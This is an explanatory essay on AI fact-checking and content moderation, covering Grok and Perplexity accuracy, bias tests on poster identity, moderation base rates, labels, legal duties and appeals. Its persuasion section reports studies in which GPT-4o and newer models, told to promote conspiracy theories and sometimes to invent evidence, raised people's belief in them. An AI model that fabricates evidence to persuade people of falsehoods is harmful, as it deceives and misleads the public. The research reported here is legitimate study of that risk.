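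Grok and Perplexity could still share a bias. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, argues that Grok and its rivals converge on the same view of reality because they learn from very similar data. If so, a second bot's verdict adds less than it seems to. But on posts both had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed only 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other false, and their remaining disagreements were milder.

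The team also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Rand reported that Grok 4 also reached 64% when the researchers used it through the developer interface instead of the public bot. A later version of the study used 188 posts. In that version, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

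So Grok came close to matching human fact-checkers, but mainly because they often disagreed with each other. These figures also can't show whether a bot is politically fair, because all its mistakes could fall on one party. With 50 posts from each party, the margin of error on the difference between the two agreement rates would be nearly 20 percentage points, far too wide to detect a modest bias.

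The partisan gap in the bots' ratings is also hard to interpret because users chose the posts, and nobody knows whether their choices narrowed or widened it. If users questioned Republicans' posts on weaker grounds, they would probably have sent the bots more accurate Republican posts, which would narrow the gap. If they asked about only the most outlandish Republican posts but a wider range of Democratic ones, that would widen it.

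In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when people knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

### Whether the poster's identity changes the verdict

A bot on X may see a post's author as well as its text. If the bot rates Republicans' posts lower partly because Republicans wrote them, it is biased even if Republicans do post more falsehoods. In one sign of such bias, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found that ChatGPT disproportionately rejected statements about the German far-right party AfD, even when it lacked the knowledge to judge them.

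The cleanest way to test for such an effect is to keep the claim the same and change only the person posting it. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) did this in *From Leniency to Suspicion* by varying the poster's job. They attached invented profiles to claims that PolitiFact had rated, including one about Connecticut's share of slot machine revenue. In one part of the study, the same poster appeared as a line cook, a warehouse lead, an accountant and a vice-president of a logistics company, with every other detail unchanged.

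Researchers compared six families of open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Only models trained with an open recipe called Tülu 3 became more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job. The effect was less than one percentage point. Meta's post-training of the same Llama model didn't produce it, so the recipe seems to be responsible rather than the underlying model.

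Such a small effect could easily be noise, since training also changed how models reacted to details that can't matter, such as the poster's star sign or favourite colour. AlDahoul and Zaki measured those changes and counted a job effect only if it was clearly larger. They also repeated the test on new claims. The original version of the model they studied most closely was slightly lenient towards people with lower-status jobs. Post-training reversed this tendency in the model's probabilities, but in its final true-or-false verdicts it mostly removed the leniency without creating a clear bias the other way.

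In October 2026 they ran a similar test on seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None was more suspicious of posters with lower-status jobs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly lenient towards them.

All seven did give a claim a higher chance of being false if the poster's profile showed that fact-checkers had rated two earlier posts false. But a poster's record, like the tallies of past ratings in LIAR, depends partly on which posts fact-checkers chose to check.

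AlDahoul and Zaki also labelled some posters as proud Democrats or proud Republicans, using 552 politically neutral claims. Post-training made two Llama-based models more suspicious of the Republicans relative to the Democrats, and had the opposite effect on a third model. The largest change was equivalent to about 2.6 percentage points for a claim on which the model was evenly split. AlDahoul and Zaki treat these results as secondary and didn't report a party test for the commercial models.

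### Separating biased labels from uneven falsehood

Models that learn from fact-checkers' verdicts can pick up a political lean either because the labels are unfair or because they are fair but record more falsehoods from one side. We can't tell which from the label totals alone. In a dataset described in *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023), journalists had labelled 53% of Barack Obama's checked statements true and 21% of Donald Trump's. The gap could reflect the two men's honesty, the journalists' standards, which statements they chose to check, or all three.

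An invented example shows how opposite causes can produce identical totals.

| | Claims that are really false | False claims labelled false | True claims labelled false | All claims labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair labels, side A | 60% | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Fair labels, side B | 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% |
| Biased labels, side A | 50% | 98% | 18% | 58% |
| Biased labels, side B | 50% | 82% | 2% | 42% |

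Even perfectly accurate labels can produce a politically biased model. If most of one side's claims in the training data are false, the model may learn to treat that side's vocabulary as a sign of falsehood and penalise true claims that use it.

To separate the causes, researchers could start with a random sample of widely seen factual claims from both parties. Claims chosen by fact-checkers wouldn't be enough on their own, because fact-checkers publish few favourable verdicts. According to figures that Wack and Warren cite, 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's gave a verdict of "true" or "mostly true". By contrast, when X users asked Grok about posts in early 2026 and it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true.

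Professional fact-checkers would label each claim in their usual way, with the speaker's name visible. Separate teams with members from both parties would then check the same claims against public records, with the names hidden. The researchers would keep only the claims on which a team's members agreed, and train copies of one model on four versions of the data:

| | Claims in their original proportions | Equal numbers of true and false claims from each side |
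|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' usual labels | Both causes could tilt the model | Only biased labels could |
| Mixed teams' labels | Only uneven falsehood could | Neither should |

If the model still leaned politically in the bottom-right version, the cause would probably be pretraining, writing style, or a mistake that both halves of the teams shared.

The test claims need to be checkable without political judgement. Suppose official records put unemployment at 4.5%. The researchers could write one false claim that it was 3.5%, which favours the president, and another that it was 5.5%, which favours the opposition. The errors are the same size, so a fair model should catch both equally often. Using figures from presidents of both parties would let the researchers distinguish support for one party from support for whoever is in office.

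For each side, the researchers would record how often the model rejected true claims and how often it accepted false ones. If the model rejected about 20% of true claims, they would need roughly 1,000 true claims from each side to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They should also score matched opinions like those in Fulay and colleagues' test, but report them separately because opinions have no correct answer.

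AlDahoul and Zaki's precautions would be useful here too. The researchers should check that each model can tell true claims from false ones at all, measure how it responds to irrelevant details, fix the analysis in advance and confirm any result on new claims. They should also try several training recipes and several pretrained models, including some much larger than Pythia.

A developer could use the results to decide what to fix. If biased labels caused the lean, the developer should replace them. If the lean arose because one side's claims in the training data were more often false, the developer should add true claims from that side and leave the labels alone, because changing accurate labels to balance the two sides would teach the model falsehoods.

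## What a platform should do with a claim judged false

Even after an accurate, even-handed verdict, a platform must decide what to do with the post. It can remove the post, show it to fewer people, attach a warning label, add context beneath it, have a chatbot correct the claim in conversation, or leave the post alone. The best choice depends on how likely the verdict is to be right, how much harm the response would prevent, and how much damage it would do if the verdict is wrong.

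### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform runs a moderation model on 100,000 posts. The model catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| Share of posts that are false | False posts flagged | Other posts flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22,500 | 3,750 | 86% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 180 | 4,990 | 3.5% |

The model is equally good in every row, but when falsehoods are rare, there are many more true posts for it to flag by mistake. If s is the share of posts that are false, c the share of those that the model catches, and w the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, then:

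share of flags that are right = sc / (sc + (1 − s)w)

The top row resembles the European count for TikTok, which covered only topics prone to falsehood. A platform that scans everything, including holiday photos and football clips, is probably nearer the lower rows. The same model would do much better on posts that users have questioned, such as those they ask Grok about, because falsehoods are much more common among them.

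A model's overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. In the bottom row, the model classifies about 95% of the posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.8% correctly.

Human review makes flags more accurate. Suppose reviewers check the 5,170 flags in the bottom row and, like the model, catch 90% of falsehoods and wrongly condemn 5% of other posts. They would confirm 162 correct flags and about 250 mistaken ones, raising the share of correct flags from 3.5% to 39%. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Review would help less if both made the same mistakes, such as treating the same jokes as factual claims.

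### When acting does more good than harm

Let p be the probability that a post is false. Let B be the harm that a response would prevent if the post is false, and C the damage it would do if the post is not. The platform should act only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

pB > (1 − p)C

Rearranging this gives a minimum probability:

p > C / (B + C)

Removing a post usually prevents the most harm, but it also does the most damage when the platform has misjudged the claim. The author loses an audience, readers lose something true, and people who might have spotted the platform's error cannot see the post. If the platform attaches a mistaken note instead, the post stays up and readers can compare the two.

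The table below uses invented values for a false post that would do 100 units of harm if the platform left it alone.

| Response | Harm prevented if the post is false | Damage if it is not | Better than doing nothing if p is above | Best of the options if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | 20 | 5 | 20% | 20–70% |
| Reduced reach | 60 | 100 | 62.5% | 70–88% |
| Removal | 100 | 400 | 80% | above 88% |

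The last column is stricter because a platform that can reduce a post's reach should compare removal with reduced reach rather than with doing nothing. Removal prevents 40 more units of harm than reduced reach but risks 300 more units of damage, so it is worthwhile only if p is above about 88%.

With these values, a flag with a 27% chance of being right justifies adding context but nothing stronger. A flag with a 3.5% chance justifies no public action, though the platform could send the post to a reviewer. If the model gives each post a well-calibrated probability, the platform can use that instead of the average for all flags.

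More harmful claims justify acting on weaker evidence. If a post would do ten times as much harm, perhaps by recommending a poisonous cure, and the damage from mistakes stayed the same, removal would be the best option once the probability that the claim is false reached about 43%. Harm also depends on who sees the post. A small group sees most false content, so a platform that looks only at total views could underestimate the harm to that group.

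Researchers can estimate p much better than B or C. The evidence on how much misinformation changes behaviour is thin, and how bad it is to silence a true statement is partly a moral judgement. Someone who values wrongful removal at 100 units instead of 400 would accept removal over inaction when p is 50%. The formula can't resolve that disagreement, but people can use it to tell whether they disagree about the facts of a post or about how bad a mistake would be.

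Platforms also need to apply the rule carefully to content that is accurate but misleading. Removing the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the Miami doctor would remove a true report, however likely it was to mislead. Adding context works better because it can correct the false implication and leave the facts in place.

### Labels and reduced reach

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants saw true and false news posts, and some saw warning labels on most of the false ones. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

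These effects are sizeable for such a simple measure, but platforms label a much smaller share of falsehoods than the researchers did. Labelling only some falsehoods can lead people to assume that the unlabelled ones are true. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites evidence for this "implied truth effect" and for a "tainted truth effect", in which mistaken warnings lower trust in accurate news.

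Results are weaker in a more lifelike setting. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) tested labels in a simulated social media feed for Republican participants, where invented posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump. Labels lowered engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Labels attributed to AI worked best, while those attributed to independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect.

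That is consistent with Martel and Rand, because Hegemann counted any reaction, repost or comment, and someone may comment on a post without believing it. Her participants were also judging claims by their own party's leader. The advantage for AI labels may be recent. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes a 2020 experiment in which fact-checkers' labels deterred sharing more than AI labels did, and Hegemann notes that AI labels from that period even made Republicans share more false information.

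There is less public evidence on reduced reach, because outsiders can rarely experiment with a platform's ranking. For *It's the algorithm*, researchers worked with a web search engine to collect nearly half a million observations of people using results pages that contained links to misinformation sites. Ranking those links lower reduced engagement with them. The study measured actual behaviour rather than survey answers, but people may behave differently when searching than when scrolling through a feed.

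### When an AI writes the fact-check

A chatbot can explain a verdict that a label only states, but the explanation helps only if it is right. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some saw ones by people, and some saw none.

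ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. Compulsory AI fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

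The average concealed some clearer effects. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT labelled them false. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it gave an uncertain answer, perhaps because people expected a checker to reject anything false. So a platform can't assume that answering "unverifiable" is harmless.

Current models do much better on true headlines than earlier ones. He and colleagues gave 705 Americans chatbots built on GPT-5.1, with web search. One chatbot used left-leaning news outlets and expressed left-leaning principles, and the other did the same for the right. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot. Across two experiments, the chatbots correctly identified 80–91% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones.

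| What the chatbot did | Average change in trust, experiment 1 | Average change in trust, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Called a true headline true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| Called a false headline false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Called a true headline false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Called a false headline true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A chatbot's perceived politics made no difference to how well it reduced trust in false headlines, though it mattered a little for true ones. In the first experiment, participants' trust in a true headline that favoured the opposing side rose less when the chatbot also seemed to be on that side. In the second, participants chose their chatbot, and 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the one that matched their politics.

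These results are encouraging about partisanship, but both chatbots had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, which made them less partisan than a chatbot could be. A famous brand may also divide people more than an anonymous research tool does, as Grok did in the experiment by Renault and colleagues.

The larger worry is that people followed the chatbots even when the chatbots were wrong. Suppose a platform used the model from the table of flags, with 2% of posts false, and displayed only its "false" verdicts. If each verdict had the effect that He and colleagues measured in their first experiment, the 4,900 mistaken ones would in total reduce trust in true posts by more than three times as much as the 1,800 correct ones would reduce trust in false posts. Confirming true posts as well would offset this, but few platforms would want to show a verdict on every post.

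Readers don't always follow a wrong verdict, though. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of intervention across platforms and found that the benefits disappeared when the interventions contained errors. The platform loses the intended benefit whether readers believe a wrong verdict or learn to ignore the system.

### Talking people out of a belief

Longer conversations can do more than labels to reduce false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total, on average. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker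 rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true and the other as misleading.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people and still show a reduction of about 20%. Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

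Follow-up studies suggest that the AI's arguments are what reduce belief in false claims. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election talked to an AI about those claims, talked to it about something else, or read a simple statement that their theory was wrong. The conversations about fraud reduced belief more than either alternative, so labels that give only a verdict may be less effective than arguments against the claim. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human, and *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* found a substantial effect on beliefs closely tied to identity.

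All these participants had agreed to take part in a study. Costello, Pennycook and Rand think few committed believers would choose to debate a chatbot. A platform could offer the debate under a post, but the people who accepted might be those who already had doubts.

AI persuasion can also spread falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told an AI to argue for or against it. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

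The researchers then told the model to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against them instead, while its effect when debunking them barely changed. The remaining 4.6-point effect suggests that rules covering only false statements may not fully prevent a model from promoting conspiracies.

Newer models varied more. When told to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a persuasive model that resists this misuse, but the other three companies' default safeguards did not prevent it.

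Corrections worked well even after a successful deception. When a second conversation with GPT-4o rebutted the false claims made in the first, people's belief fell below its level before the first conversation. But participants were corrected immediately, while they were still paying attention, and with an admission that the AI had misled them, and few people who see a false post get all three.

### What the law requires

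In the EU, the UK and the US, a platform generally may act against false but lawful speech and generally has no duty to remove it. Platforms' other legal obligations differ between the three.

| | Must a platform act? | May it act? | What does it owe the author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | It need not remove the post, but the largest platforms must reduce systemic risks | Yes, under its published terms | Reasons, a complaints process and access to an outside dispute body |
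| UK | Not to protect adults, though some duties protect children | Yes, under its terms | A complaints process |
| US | No | Yes | Mostly whatever its own terms promise |

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, civic debate and public health, but it doesn't make misinformation illegal. Platforms can reduce these risks by changing how they rank or label content. Companies that fail in their duties can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A voluntary code on disinformation became part of this framework in 2025. Critics can fairly say that large fines for failing to reduce a "risk" encourage platforms to remove lawful posts to be safe. But the Act also requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they enforce their terms.

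The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 concentrates on illegal content and on protecting children. Parliament dropped proposed duties covering lawful content that might harm adults. It is an offence to send a message that one knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause its audience non-trivial psychological or physical harm. Someone who sincerely shares a bogus cure doesn't commit this offence, but a post encouraging people to swallow something dangerous may still fall under the duties to protect children.

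In the US, the First Amendment protects most false statements from government punishment, with exceptions such as fraud and defamation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as protected expression. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they host and what they remove in good faith. That protection covers other people's content, so it may not apply to a company whose own chatbot writes a defamatory correction. Removing a post could therefore be legally safer for an American platform than explaining what is wrong with it.

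### The case for open argument

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should silence an opinion for being false. The people silencing it may be wrong, it may contain part of the truth, and even a wholly false opinion forces others to understand why they reject it. Facebook's 107-day ban on claims that the coronavirus was man-made is an example of his first reason. Removal also makes such mistakes harder to discover by hiding the arguments that might expose them.

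The experiments with AI dialogues give Mill's side some support. If eight minutes of evidence can shift a conspiracy theorist's beliefs, persuasion is a more realistic alternative to removal than many people assumed.

But the argument works only if people see the reply, and the typical note on X appears after most of the reposting is over. Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 opinion in *Whitney v. California* is a classic American defence of answering bad speech with more speech, but he limited the principle to cases where there is time for discussion, which someone about to drink methanol as a cure doesn't have.

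Truth does not reliably win when people hear both sides. GPT-4o persuaded people of conspiracy theories about as well as it dissuaded them. But truth had an advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' last experiment, arguing against a theory cut the share of participants who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by less than 9 points with any model. People may be more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe.

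A platform that ranks posts also can't stay entirely out of the argument, because its software already decides which posts reach millions of people. Declining to promote a false post takes away an advantage the platform gave it, which intrudes much less than deleting it. The reply to Mill therefore strongly supports adding context and lowering a post's rank, but it justifies removal only when the claim is very probably false and the harm is serious and too quick for an answer to prevent. Mill's argument should prevail when a claim is contested, because the platform then has no sound verdict to enforce.

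### Appeals and error rates

Any system that acts on thousands of posts will make mistakes, so authors need a way to challenge its decisions. A useful notice to the author would identify the exact claim, the verdict, the evidence and the penalty. Without these details, the author can't tell whether to dispute the facts or the platform's reading of them. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. EU law partly meets this standard by barring platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

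The share of decisions reversed on appeal is a poor measure of how often a platform is wrong, because most people don't appeal. Suppose the platform acts on all 6,700 flags from the example in which 2% of posts are false. If 10% of the 4,900 wrongly flagged authors appeal, and reviewers uphold all of those appeals, the platform will have reversed only 7% of its decisions, even though 73% were wrong.

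Platforms should therefore have independent reviewers check a random sample of decisions without seeing the original verdicts. The sample should include posts the model left alone, because people can't appeal against falsehoods they haven't noticed. It also has to be large. When 0.2% of posts are false, the example model misses 20 falsehoods among 94,830 unflagged posts, so a random 1,000 of those posts would probably contain none. Reviewers can find more by sampling heavily from posts that the model almost flagged or that many people saw, but they then need to adjust the totals for the uneven sampling.

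The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but a single figure isn't enough. Suppose 4% of side A's posts and 1% of side B's are false, and the model catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones on each side. About 57% of the flags on A's posts would be mistaken, compared with 85% of those on B's. Side B could call the model biased because most of the flags on its posts are wrong, although a true post from either side has the same chance of being flagged. Publishing both the share of flags that are mistaken and the share of true posts that are flagged, for each side, language and type of penalty, would make this clear to readers.

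### Verdicts that expire

An appeal corrects only one of the millions of posts that a mistaken rule can affect. Evans and colleagues warn that a fixed mechanism for deciding what is true could accidentally "ossify" the notion of truth. One safeguard is to have the penalty for each verdict expire on a set date unless someone reviews the evidence and renews it.

How long a platform waits before reviewing a verdict should depend on how quickly the evidence might change. A verdict about the cause of a new outbreak might last a month, while one about whether vaccines cause autism might last several years. New evidence should trigger an earlier review, but repeated demands should not, or campaigners could reopen settled questions by complaining. If a review is late, the platform could replace removal or reduced reach with a dated note until somebody completes the review.

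When a platform reverses a verdict, it should delete the rule that enforced it, restore the posts it removed, cancel any strikes against their authors, and tell the people who saw the label that it was wrong. It should also correct the labels in any data it uses to train moderation models, or those models could keep applying the old verdict.

Wrongly removing a post does some permanent damage, because a post restored after four months has lost most of its audience. But a platform can correct a mistaken note while people are still reading the post. Expiry dates therefore make added context much safer but do less to reduce the harm of wrongful removal.
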